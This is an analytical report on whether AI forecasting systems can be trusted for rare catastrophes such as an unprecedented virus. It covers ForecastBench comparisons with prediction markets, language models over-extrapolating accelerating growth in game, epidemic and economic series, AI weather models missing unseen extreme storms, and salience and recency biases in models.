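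In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) tested whether each of 527 entries was more accurate than the market, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had resolved by August. Of the entries, 442 were significantly less accurate. After a correction for running so many tests, none was significantly more accurate.

Cassi's system and the 2024 superforecasters came closest. Before the correction, Cassi's average Brier score was better than the market's by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was better by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the correction should not apply to these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. That is reasonable, so both probably added something to the market price. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions, the market's Brier score was 0.100 and theirs was 0.083.

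The test was slightly harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. ForecastBench scores entries against the market price on the day forecasts are due, but forecasters see the price from ten days earlier. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.077 for the newer one (lower is better), so a forecaster could beat the older price and still lose to the newer one. When Dominus asked about this choice, the institute defended it on the grounds that the systems have search tools and other aids. Most of the 442 probably lost to both prices. Dominus compared the published scores with what a forecaster would get by submitting the older price unchanged, and 204 of 273 entries did no better.

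The most useful figures for the ministry come from models that ForecastBench ran both with and without the market price. On its index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. These models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while simply repeating the price would have scored 70.9. They were basic models without search tools like those in Cassi's system, so the best systems would presumably lose less accuracy without the price. But no active market exists for the chance of a virus that has never existed, so a forecaster that depends on market prices for its accuracy would have to estimate that chance without them.

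Even where a prediction market exists, its forecasts can be wrong, and an AI that copies them would repeat the errors. A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

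Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of an AI forecaster on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The test was small, since there are normally only eight such decisions a year. It still suggests asking how often a tool departs from the consensus and whether it is usually right when it does.

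### How many of the questions were about catastrophes?

Perhaps 3–5% of the 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament concerned rare catastrophes. The examples Metaculus gives include how many cars Tesla would deliver, whether OpenAI would file to sell shares and what petrol would cost in April, none of which is a catastrophe. Of the platform's 17 categories, "Health & Pandemics" and "Nuclear Technology & Risks" seem most likely to contain one. If the questions were spread evenly across the categories, those two would hold about 35. If a fifth of those concerned a rare and severe event, that would be seven, and a few questions about major wars might bring the total to between ten and fifteen. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true share could well be lower.

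Even ten such questions would barely affect the result. Suppose the spring tournament had asked whether the ministry's virus would appear and kill 2 million people within four months, and the true chance was about 1 in 600. Suppose also that the professionals gave the correct probability, while the bots gave 1 in 3,000, as the ministry's officials would. If nothing happened, the bots would gain 0.13 points on that question despite their less accurate forecast, or about 0.001 points on the average over all 99 shared questions. Only a catastrophe would reveal their mistake, and at three tournaments a year, the expected wait for one would be 200 years.

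ForecastBench includes many unlikely events. Dominus found that half of its market questions, about 125 a round, have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. But an unlikely event isn't necessarily a catastrophe; it could be a long-shot candidate winning an election. The dataset questions, which make up the automatic half of the benchmark, include counts of political violence that would rise if a war suddenly broke out. Those are probably the closest that half comes to covering catastrophes.

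The unlikely events could still be useful for checking whether things given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, but they are less useful for showing that a forecaster is better than the market. Dominus found that forecasters compared best with the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when the market was nearly certain. This is partly unavoidable, because a price that is already almost right leaves little to improve. But it means the leaders' scores come mainly from questions unlike the ministry's.

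The ministry also wants to know how many people the virus will kill if the laboratories are built, and how many if they aren't. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI had probably improved but was still behind top superforecasters. A tool could therefore rank the virus correctly on the list but be much less reliable about what to do next.

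### Unlikely events in American politics

Bright Line Watch, a research project that surveys political scientists about the health of American democracy, has set up a comparison closer to the ministry's problem. Some of the political events it asks about are unlikely but would matter a great deal. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives forecasts and explanations from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, beside forecasts from the Metaculus community. For six of the events, it also gives the median forecast of the experts in Bright Line Watch's survey.

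Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July, a gap long enough to affect small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in the six months from mid-June and is equally likely in any week. If it hasn't happened after six weeks, the chance that it will happen in the remaining time is only 3.9%. One forecast could therefore be about a fifth lower than another just because it was made later.

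Bright Line Watch shows the experts' answers both as they gave them and after a "pessimism calibration" that corrects for their tendency to expect the worst. That tendency is the opposite of the ministry's first error. Specialists who spend their careers studying threats to democracy may well overestimate them, and in that case an AI forecast lower than theirs could be more accurate.

But a correction like this needs a long track record. If experts correctly give a 10% chance to each of ten independent threats, there is a 35% chance that none will happen. Someone looking only at those ten would conclude that the experts were too pessimistic and lower their next forecast, which might be for a threat they were right to fear. The comparison itself will have the same problem. If each of the six events has a 5% chance, there is a 74% chance that none will happen. In that case, the forecaster who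 gave the lowest probabilities will look best.

The published explanations may be more useful than the scores. If an AI system gives 1% and the experts give 6%, a reader can check whether the system's explanation mentions the court ruling or threat that worried the experts. Officials could check the virus forecast in the same way, years before they know whether it was right.

### When a 5% event happens

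In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which top human and AI forecasters had both given about a 5% chance that summer. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems.

This one miss is weak evidence that the forecasters were badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to twenty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen, and has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. A critic who searches sixty such forecasts for an embarrassing miss has a 95% chance of finding one. People remember the Millennium forecast because the event happened, and they have probably forgotten most of the 5% forecasts for events that didn't.

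The result would mean more if someone had picked this question in advance as the only test. The event was ten times as likely to happen if its true chance was 50% rather than 5%. Someone who initially saw a 10% probability that the 50% figure was right, and a 90% probability that the 5% figure was, should have raised the first probability to about 53% after the event. That is a large change but not proof, and it holds only if the critic didn't choose the question because the forecast had missed.

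The forecast is also easy to understand. The prizes date from 2000, and until 2026 mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, a rate of about 4% a year. A forecaster who started from that rate and adjusted slightly for better AI would arrive at about 5%. AI had changed how quickly people could solve hard problems, so the old rate was a poor guide. Todd's scorecard contains other forecasts that were too low for much the same reason. Together they are better evidence of a fault than the Millennium question alone, though they are not independent of one another.

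The agreement between people and machines matters more to the ministry. If it had bought an AI forecaster for a second opinion on something unprecedented, in this case it would have got the same answer that people gave.

### A panel of simulated experts

For many risks, governments consult specialists instead of holding forecasting tournaments. They sometimes use the Delphi method, in which each expert gives an estimate privately, an organiser circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. This can take months. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes replacing the experts with a language model that plays several specialists with different backgrounds. The simulated specialists revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons, and the process takes minutes.

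Researchers can't directly check a simulated panel's estimates for most of the risks that interest them, so *Scalable Delphi* tested the panel on how often AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks, which can be measured. Its estimates closely followed the real success rates. This is a sensible first test, because a panel that failed it would not be worth consulting about anything harder.

But many of those success rates were in the middle of the scale, and an error that is harmless there can be enormous near zero. A panel whose estimates are always five percentage points too high would put tasks with true success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at 25%, 45%, 65% and 85%. Its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true rates, and few users would mind the difference. But if the same panel put the virus's yearly chance at 5.5% instead of 0.5%, the expected toll would rise from 10,000 deaths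 a year to 110,000. An estimate of 0.05%, less than half a percentage point too low, would cut the expected toll to 1,000.

The panel's evidence is different too. To estimate how often an AI system will complete a hacking task, the panel can place the task between easier and harder ones with known results. For a virus worse than any on record, it has no worse case to compare. The simulated specialists also come from a single model, so if ten of them agree on 1 in 1,000, the minister should give their agreement much less weight than agreement among ten real epidemiologists who had worked in different countries.

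A better test would use rare events whose frequency is known but unpublished, so that the model could not have learned the answer in training. An insurer's private records of factory explosions or dam failures might work. If the panel could tell a 1-in-200 yearly risk from a 1-in-1,000 one for such events, officials would have some reason to take its estimate for the virus seriously.

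## AI forecasts of extreme outcomes

Even with a perfect probability for the ministry's virus, officials would need a range for how many people it might kill, especially the upper end, to decide how many hospital beds and laboratories to pay for. In a May 2026 study, Merrill and colleagues asked 29 language models for such ranges. The more capable models made worse long-range forecasts when a quantity had been growing faster and faster and might suddenly stop growing.

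### Civilisations paused at turn 60

The researchers used FreeCiv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight, because the outcomes of new games could not be in any model's training data. Computer players competed, and the researchers paused each game at turn 60. A program then wrote a report of about 350 lines on each civilisation's treasury, territory and population. The language models used the report to estimate the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as one civilisation's treasury at a later turn. A 90th percentile of 800 gold means an estimated 90% chance that the treasury will hold 800 or less. The game then continued, and the researchers scored the estimates with CRPS, which adds up the squared error at every threshold.

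In *ForecastBench-Sim*, a June paper on the benchmark, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) checked that nine models could read the reports by asking them about turn 60 itself, and the models made almost no mistakes. Questions about later turns were much harder. On the yes-or-no questions, the best model had a Brier score of 0.220, only a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Ten people who tried 24 of the range questions did no better as a group than someone spreading their bets evenly over the possible answers.

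Merrill and colleagues compared the models' forecasting accuracy with their rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard AI tests. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models were always more accurate, and −1 that they were always less accurate. For forecasts of ranges, the correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead but −0.42 at 210 turns ahead. It was +0.45 for yes-or-no questions about the same games, so a benchmark with only such questions would have shown the usual benefit from a better model.

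The reversal came from quantities that can collapse. Treasuries ended more than 40% below their peak in 91% of games, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35–48% of games. At 210 turns, the more capable models did worse on all four quantities, although only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. They did slightly better on the number of technologies, which can't fall, and on the overall score, which rarely falls far.

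### An epidemic and a straight line

A strategy game is too complicated to show what causes this. The researchers therefore generated 50 artificial epidemics with the SIR model, a standard set of equations that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number infected, N is the whole population and β measures how easily the disease spreads. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow by a nearly constant percentage a day. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a health measure cut β by 30–70%, and infections later declined. The language models received the first 60 days as bare numbers, with no hint that they described a disease, and forecast up to 210 days further.

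The correlation between model capability and accuracy was −0.62 for series in which growth accelerated before a crash. For control series that grew in a straight line and then dropped suddenly, it was +0.61, and it was also positive when the drop was permanent. The better models therefore did worse only when the growth before the crash was accelerating.

Suppose daily cases have doubled every ten days and reached 1,000, and two models forecast daily cases 70 days ahead. The weaker model accounts only for the upward trend, and gives a 10th percentile of 500 and a 90th percentile of 5,000. The stronger model extrapolates seven more doublings and puts its 90th percentile at 128,000, but its 10th percentile is also 500. A lockdown then slows the spread, and the actual figure is 2,000.

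Pinball loss is the part of CRPS that scores a single percentile. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is a tenth of the gap if the outcome is below the estimate, and nine-tenths of the gap if it is above. The weaker model's penalty is 0.1 × 3,000 = 300, and the stronger model's is 0.1 × 126,000 = 12,600. If the doubling had continued, the weaker model's penalty would have been 110,700 and the stronger model's zero.

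The strategy game showed a similar pattern. For the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation between model capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210, while the correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. The stronger models gave too much weight to the possibility of continued growth, but they were no worse than the weaker ones at allowing for a collapse.

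Models from different companies differ in many ways, so the researchers also used 100 artificial epidemics to compare a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without post-training. At 210 days, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Some forecasts were impossibly high, and the larger post-trained model had an average error of about 4 × 10^54 cases a day in populations of at most a million people. A ministry could automatically reject forecasts that exceeded the population, but a forecast that was only twenty times too high might pass.

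### Carla, Dev and 50,000 cases

The same forecasts can look good on a yes-or-no question and bad on CRPS. Carla and Dev each forecast how many weekly cases an outbreak will cause in five months. Carla follows the growth curve and gives a 10% chance that the outbreak will be over, a 50% chance of 2,000 cases and a 40% chance of 50,000. Dev gives a 40% chance that it will be over and a 60% chance of 2,000 cases. The actual number is 2,000.

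| Threshold | Carla's forecast | Dev's forecast | Carla's squared error | Dev's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 cases | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| At least 2,000 | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Each of the 48 thresholds from 3,000 to 50,000 | 40% | 0% | 0.16 each | 0 each |
| CRPS (sum) | | | 7.70 | 0.32 |

Carla would have won easily if the only question had been "Will there be at least 1,000 cases?" She loses on CRPS because it also includes 48 higher thresholds that nobody asked about.

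Merrill and colleagues checked that the reversal did not come from asking two sets of questions. They converted the models' ranges for the four collapsible quantities into yes-or-no forecasts, and the correlation with capability was +0.50, compared with −0.51 when they scored the same ranges with CRPS. On historical measles data, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds tested, which were within the range of case numbers that had occurred. The stronger models lost their advantage at much higher thresholds.

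For a ministry worried about neglect, though, the forecaster with the worse CRPS may be the better one. Suppose one outbreak in ten reaches 50,000 cases and the other nine stop at 2,000. Carla's 40% is too high, but Dev gives no chance to a disaster that happens 10% of the time. When it does happen, Carla's CRPS is 17.30 and Dev's is 48.32. Over many outbreaks, however, Dev still has the better average, 5.12 against Carla's 8.66. Carla's average would be better only if more than about 19% of outbreaks reached 50,000 cases. A CRPS ranking can therefore place a model that ignores a catastrophe above one that overestimates its probability.

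### House prices, hyperinflation and measles

The researchers then gave the models real data, again as unlabelled numbers. These are the correlations between capability and accuracy on CRPS:

| Series | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | 19 metropolitan areas | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices during hyperinflation | 12 episodes | −0.59 |
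| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 state-seasons | −0.41 |
| US influenza | 50 regional seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

The influenza result fits the explanation, because influenza seasons rise much less steeply than the worst measles seasons. The measles result is the most persuasive of the five, because the researchers took every usable state-season (one state's cases from July to the next June) between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. For the first three rows, they picked periods in which they already knew that growth had stopped, which favours forecasters who expect it to stop. On measles, the more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse by 12 weeks.

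Whether this error leads to neglect depends on what is growing. If a model wrongly forecasts that an epidemic will keep accelerating, it exaggerates the disaster, and officials might close schools for an outbreak that was about to end. In the housing data, the disaster was the end of the boom. The models were given prices only up to December 2005, shortly before the American crash. A forecast that extended the boom would have led to neglect by giving a bank regulator who relied on it less reason to prepare for the crash.

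### "But following the trend..."

People who ask for a forecast normally say what the numbers measure, so the researchers also tried naming the subject. On COVID-19, giving the country and the starting date changed the correlation from about −0.5 to +0.39, so more capable models now tended to forecast better. Naming the subject also removed the reversal for house prices and reduced it for measles, but made no difference for hyperinflation.

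When the researchers separately asked four models what had been happening to each of the 12 economies, 46 of the 48 answers identified the inflationary crisis. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s even included the right possibility, that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)". But it continued with "But following the trend..." and gave median estimates about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue did not improve the forecasts for COVID-19 or hyperinflation either.

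COVID-19 may have been easier for the models because their training data included so much about how its first waves ended. If so, naming a virus that has never caused an outbreak would probably help the ministry less. Merrill and colleagues don't know why the models used information from their training data in one case and not in the other.

They also list several limits. They chose most of their real examples because the trend broke, so they can't say how often this failure would happen in practice. The samples of 12 hyperinflations and 19 housing markets are small. Except in the Llama comparison, they compared existing models and did not vary capability themselves. Some results depend on which models they included. Without the three Mistral models, the measles correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant.

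Most of the tests on number series used the models' lowest reasoning setting, but when three of the strongest models reasoned for longer, their scores on long-range measles forecasts changed very little. The models also worked without the news searches and multiple drafts that systems like Cassi's use. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6.

### Newer models, different questions

In a second paper from November, *ForecastBench-Sim*, the same group (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered questions about the strategy game, a simulated city and simulated epidemics. The group replayed each situation 1,000 times so they could compare a forecast with the whole spread of possible outcomes instead of a single result. This time the more capable models gave better ranges in all three settings. The correlation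 between capability and range quality was +0.59 in the game, +0.75 in the epidemics and +0.82 in the city.

The newer models' better results may partly reflect changes in the questions. The epidemic reports stated how the disease spread and described a region of only 5,000 people, and the forecasts were for 20 and 40 days ahead, all of which left less room for wild extrapolation. In the game, 240 of the 300 range questions were about running totals that can't fall, such as technologies learned or cities captured. None was about treasuries, where the reversal had been strongest in the May study. The researchers did not repeat the tests on house prices, inflation or unlabelled epidemics with the newer models, which may still overshoot on such series.

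Outperforming other models is also weak evidence that a model forecasts well. When the researchers put numbers from the report into the SIR equations, which an official could do in a spreadsheet, only 7 of the 24 models forecast the epidemics better than the equations did.

Both papers also found upper percentiles that were too low, which complicates the finding that models overestimate growth. If forecasts are well calibrated, 90% of outcomes fall below the 90th percentile. In the May study's measles forecasts at 16 weeks, only 21% did, averaged across the models. In the strategy game at 210 turns, 61% did. Lee and colleagues found that 82% of measles outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile at 20 weeks, when no more than 25% should have. Telling the models what the numbers were did not fix this.

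The models' upper estimates for measles were usually too low, though this was less true of the more capable models. Those models seem to have scored worse because their high estimates were sometimes enormous, and a single forecast that is wrong by a factor of a million can outweigh hundreds of slightly better ones. A ministry that relied on the 90th percentile estimate would often have prepared too little for a growing outbreak and would occasionally have received an implausibly large one. The measles data may exaggerate how much the models underestimate, because the researchers started each series just before a rise that they knew would become a sizeable outbreak. Officials watching an early rise can't be sure that an outbreak will follow.

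### Rare events in a simulated city

The city simulator gives more direct evidence on rare events. It is an open-source version of the computer game SimCity that generates disasters such as plane crashes at random. Lee and colleagues asked about events in 15 cities up to ten game years ahead, and selected 940 questions where the true chance was above zero but no more than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, so every model overestimated these chances on average, by a factor of 3 to 20. More capable models overestimated them less.

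Some of this overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. If two cities look identical in the reports but one has a 1% chance of a fire and the other 9%, a sensible forecaster gives both 5%. That forecaster will seem too alarmist if graded only on questions with a true chance below 5%. But this probably doesn't explain an average forecast of 30%.

The format of the request also mattered. Eight of the models overestimated the rare events by an average of 15 percentage points when they answered one question at a time, but by 7 points when they answered 50 at once. The instructions included 0.65 as an example of how to write an answer, and GPT-5 Mini gave exactly 0.65 on almost a quarter of the questions it answered singly. People's estimates of extinction risk also changed with the format, though for the models the example answer seems to explain part of the change.

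These models did not neglect rare events, but a ministry still couldn't use their estimates as they stand. An error of 7 percentage points would be 14 times the virus's true yearly chance of 0.5%. Officials could ask a model about the virus alone and then in a list with the other hazards, to see whether its estimate changes.

### Deleting the strongest storms

Unlike most of the events in these tests, the virus has no precedent in the country. Researchers can't easily test how a language model would perform if its training data included nothing about severe pandemics. They can run this kind of test on AI weather models, which learn from decades of weather records, by deleting the worst storms before training.

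Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model could forecast "gray swan" tropical cyclones. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines a gray swan as an extreme event that is plausible but has not been observed. Sun and colleagues trained versions of the model, FourCastNet, with and without tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, then tested them on Category 5 storms, the strongest category. All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the version trained only on weaker storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately.

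Versions whose training data excluded strong storms from only one ocean did better, retaining some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. In a follow-up on the record rainfall in Dubai in 2024, Sun and colleagues distinguished this "translocation" from extrapolation, in which a model would predict the behavior of strong storms from weaker ones.

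Benchmark scores on everyday weather would have given a buyer comparing FourCastNet's versions no reason to suspect that one of them would fail in the worst storms. An AI forecaster with a good record on elections and petrol prices could have a similar hidden weakness.

### Record heat and the wrong comparison

Later work is more encouraging about AI weather forecasts, although it tests something easier. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models underestimated how often heat records would be broken and by how much, and did worse than conventional physics-based models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair because the two kinds of model were given different tasks.

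Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. An AI model trained to minimise squared error and limited to one number minimises its expected error by forecasting the average, 38°C. It will never forecast a record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible future, so it will show 42°C half the time.

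Wessel and colleagues compared sets of forecasts for land temperatures in 2022, with each set covering a range of possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of actual heat records were hotter than any forecast in the leading European physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also had a 24% better Brier score for records three days ahead. Statistical corrections to the physics-based forecasts reduced missed records to a similar level, but WeatherNext 2 still had better overall scores for extremes.

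AI has also improved forecasts of tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examines 178 cyclones and finds that the two AI models in operational use had a larger advantage over the physics-based forecasts near cyclones than worldwide.

These results are compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it beat the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. A July afternoon that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, so the AI models had probably learned from similar heat elsewhere. FourCastNet, however, failed when its training data contained no comparable storms from anywhere.

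One remedy is to simulate the missing examples. Hurricane Fiona stayed over the Atlantic for much of its life in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast. It followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 but was more intense. Planners can use such storms to test their defences, and developers can add them to training data. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI emulator with a physics-based climate model to produce rare extremes with less computing. Both methods need a model that is realistic under extreme conditions, which is hard to check because real examples are scarce.

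### Theory as a substitute for precedent

The lesson from the deleted storms applies only partly to language models. FourCastNet was trained only on weather records, without textbooks explaining what happens in a stronger storm. A language model's training text covers the 1918 influenza pandemic, the SIR equations and the biology of coronaviruses. Even if the ministry's country has never had a virus that killed 2 million people, a language model could reason from outbreaks elsewhere and from the theory of how diseases spread. To repeat the cyclone experiment properly with a language model, researchers would have to remove all such material, including novels about pandemics, from its training text.

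But an AI model trained on the theory may not apply it. The models had information about the hyperinflations and still extended the price curve, and most of them forecast the simulated epidemics less accurately than a textbook equation. The ministry should have its AI forecaster write down an epidemic model, fill in the numbers and run it, and have an epidemiologist check the assumptions. If the tool's stated range differs from its calculation, officials can ask why before deciding how many beds to buy.

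## Salience and recency bias in language models

A second opinion on a virus that officials have neglected is most useful when its source doesn't share their blind spots. AI forecasters learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human biases without any direct experience of floods or epidemics. These include salience bias, which means judging an event likelier because it is vivid or much discussed, and recency bias, which means giving the latest events more weight than the longer record justifies.

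Human bias could enter a language model's forecast in three ways. Pre-training text may mention some dangers far more often than others, post-training may reward answers that resemble human judgments, and a news search may fill the model's input with stories about recent events. There is direct evidence about news searches, but much less evidence about the other two.

### What people bother to write down

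Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, so text is a poor record of how often things happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) calls this "reporting bias" and explains that it makes likely and unlikely events harder for a model to tell apart. Impossible events are easier to distinguish because they hardly appear in the training text. Models can partly overcome this bias by generalising, but they still tend to reflect their training text.

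The media overreport dramatic deaths. Pachur found that people seem to resist this by drawing on deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances. A language model has no such personal experience, but its training data presumably include official death statistics. These should help it estimate the risks of heart disease and tornadoes, though no such statistics exist for a virus that has never caused an outbreak.

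*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how an imbalance in the training text could override the evidence in a prompt. In its formal model, each subject gets a starting probability equal to its share of the mentions:

starting probability = mentions of the subject / mentions of all subjects.

Suppose influenza and coronaviruses cause equal numbers of deadly outbreaks, but 900 of 1,000 training passages about such outbreaks concern influenza. An official describes to a model symptoms that are five times as likely with a coronavirus. Because the two kinds of outbreak are equally common, the chance of a coronavirus is 5/6, or 83%. A model that took its starting odds from the training passages would instead calculate (0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), or 36%, and name influenza. That answer would have supported British planners' decision to prepare only for an influenza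 pandemic.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models had absorbed real frequencies from their training text. They took ten datasets about the American population, on subjects such as health, income and crime, and turned them into questions like "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" They compared how often a model answered "yes" with the share of people in the data for whom the answer was yes. The models did poorly overall.

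This doesn't quite show that the models lacked the statistics, because a model could have learned the correct percentage and still answer "no" every time if "no" is the more likely answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Models asked to toss a coin tend to write "Heads" too often, but a model asked for the chance of heads can report 50%. Officials should ask for a probability as a number, and be wary of probabilities that a researcher has inferred from how likely the model is to produce a particular next word.

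These studies measured survey answers and word choices, not estimates of danger. A better test would ask models to estimate deaths from the 41 causes that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, then check whether the errors follow news coverage. Until someone runs that test, the claim that pre-training makes models exaggerate newsworthy dangers is plausible but unproven.

### A hundred rounds with two buttons

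People who learn about a gamble by trying it tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, checked whether language models do the same. In each of 100 rounds, a player chose between

- nothing, for certain, or
- a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10.

The gamble loses (0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 1) = 0.1 points a round on average. The players weren't told the odds, but they saw the results of both options after every round. Some models played in a running chat, while others got a list of all past results in every prompt.

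| Player | Chose the losing gamble | Chose whatever did better last round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 91% |
| People | 71% | 67% |

A player who always chose the option that won the previous round would take the gamble about 90% of the time, because the gamble wins nine rounds in ten. GPT-4o mini took it at very close to that rate, even when it could see the full record of past rounds.

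After a loss of 10 points, the models mostly avoided the gamble for one round and then behaved as if the loss had not happened. People, by contrast, were most likely to gamble in the third round after a loss and then became gradually more cautious, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern in the results.

Horowitz and Plonsky also reversed the payoffs, so that the risky option usually lost 1 point but had a 10% chance of gaining 10. This option gained slightly more than it lost on average, but the models chose it in only 14% to 49% of rounds, and people chose it in 28%. In both versions, models and people chose as though the rare outcome mattered less than it did, so a preference for risk alone doesn't explain the models' choices.

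If each round were a year, a model with this pattern would recommend building laboratories the year after an outbreak and cancelling them a year later. Homeowners reverse course more slowly, keeping their earthquake insurance for a while.

That comparison may be too harsh, because the losing gamble was only slightly bad. Even someone who averaged all 100 results perfectly would have a 45% chance of finding that the gamble had paid off so far. The models were also never asked to estimate the chance of a loss, so the experiment is direct evidence of their choices but only indirect evidence of their forecasts. Both models were small, cheap ones from 2024.

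### Newer models and what later training rewards

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.1, on three pairs of gambles. They either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. They compared each model's choices with those of a hypothetical player who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

The leading reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, matched that player closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. The 360 human participants had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people are known to depart from the average.

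The lists of past payoffs barely changed the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but they made the conversational models much less rational. Ge and colleagues estimated that, when given the lists, the three leading reasoning models gave small probabilities almost exactly the right weight, while three of the four leading conversational models gave them too much. This is the opposite of what Horowitz and Plonsky found. However, the experiments differ because the newer models read a whole history once instead of playing round after round, and Ge and colleagues warn against taking their fitted numbers too literally.

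Reading a historical record correctly is only useful if the record contains the event. Even a 100-year record has a 61% chance of containing no 1-in-200-year virus, and a perfectly rational reader with no other information would then see a risk of zero.

Post-training appears to explain much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Among models whose developers publish both versions, Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematical reasoning moved choices towards the option with the higher average payoff. They found no systematic effect from later training on human preferences between answers.

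In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, and preferences, such as which gamble to take. Newer and larger models answered more of the belief questions correctly. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Newer and larger models also gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six, and Claude 3 Opus to four. The researchers conjecture that training on human ratings taught the models human tastes, but they didn't test this.

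If the same split holds in current models, the ministry should ask its AI forecaster for the virus's probability and decide for itself how much to spend. A recommendation such as "prioritise flood defences" combines a belief with a preference, so when the recommendation is bad, officials can't easily tell which of the two is wrong.

Language models can misjudge rare events even without training on human feedback. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores* reports that base models, which have had only pre-training, consistently overestimated how uncertain outcomes were in tasks built from survey data. For an unlikely event, this means giving a probability too close to 50%. If this carries over to catastrophes, base models would overestimate the risk rather than neglect it.

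### A tied game and a border dispute

According to prospect theory, people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five models for this pattern, including the reasoning model o3, by describing the same odds once as a possible gain and once as a possible loss.

The largest effect came from a story about a championship game with two minutes left. The models chose the riskiest tactic 0.8% of the time when the score was tied and 85.6% of the time when their team was 15 points behind. Payne counts this as a human-like bias, but it looks like sensible coaching to me, because a guaranteed half point would win a tied game but wouldn't help a team that is 15 points behind.

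A border dispute scenario gives better evidence, because it has no fixed end point that could explain the difference. The models took a riskier option in 75% of cases when the story stressed losses and 32% when it stressed gains. In a story about changing careers, though, they were more cautious when facing a loss. When Payne gave two of the models the same choices as math problems without a story, the effect disappeared.

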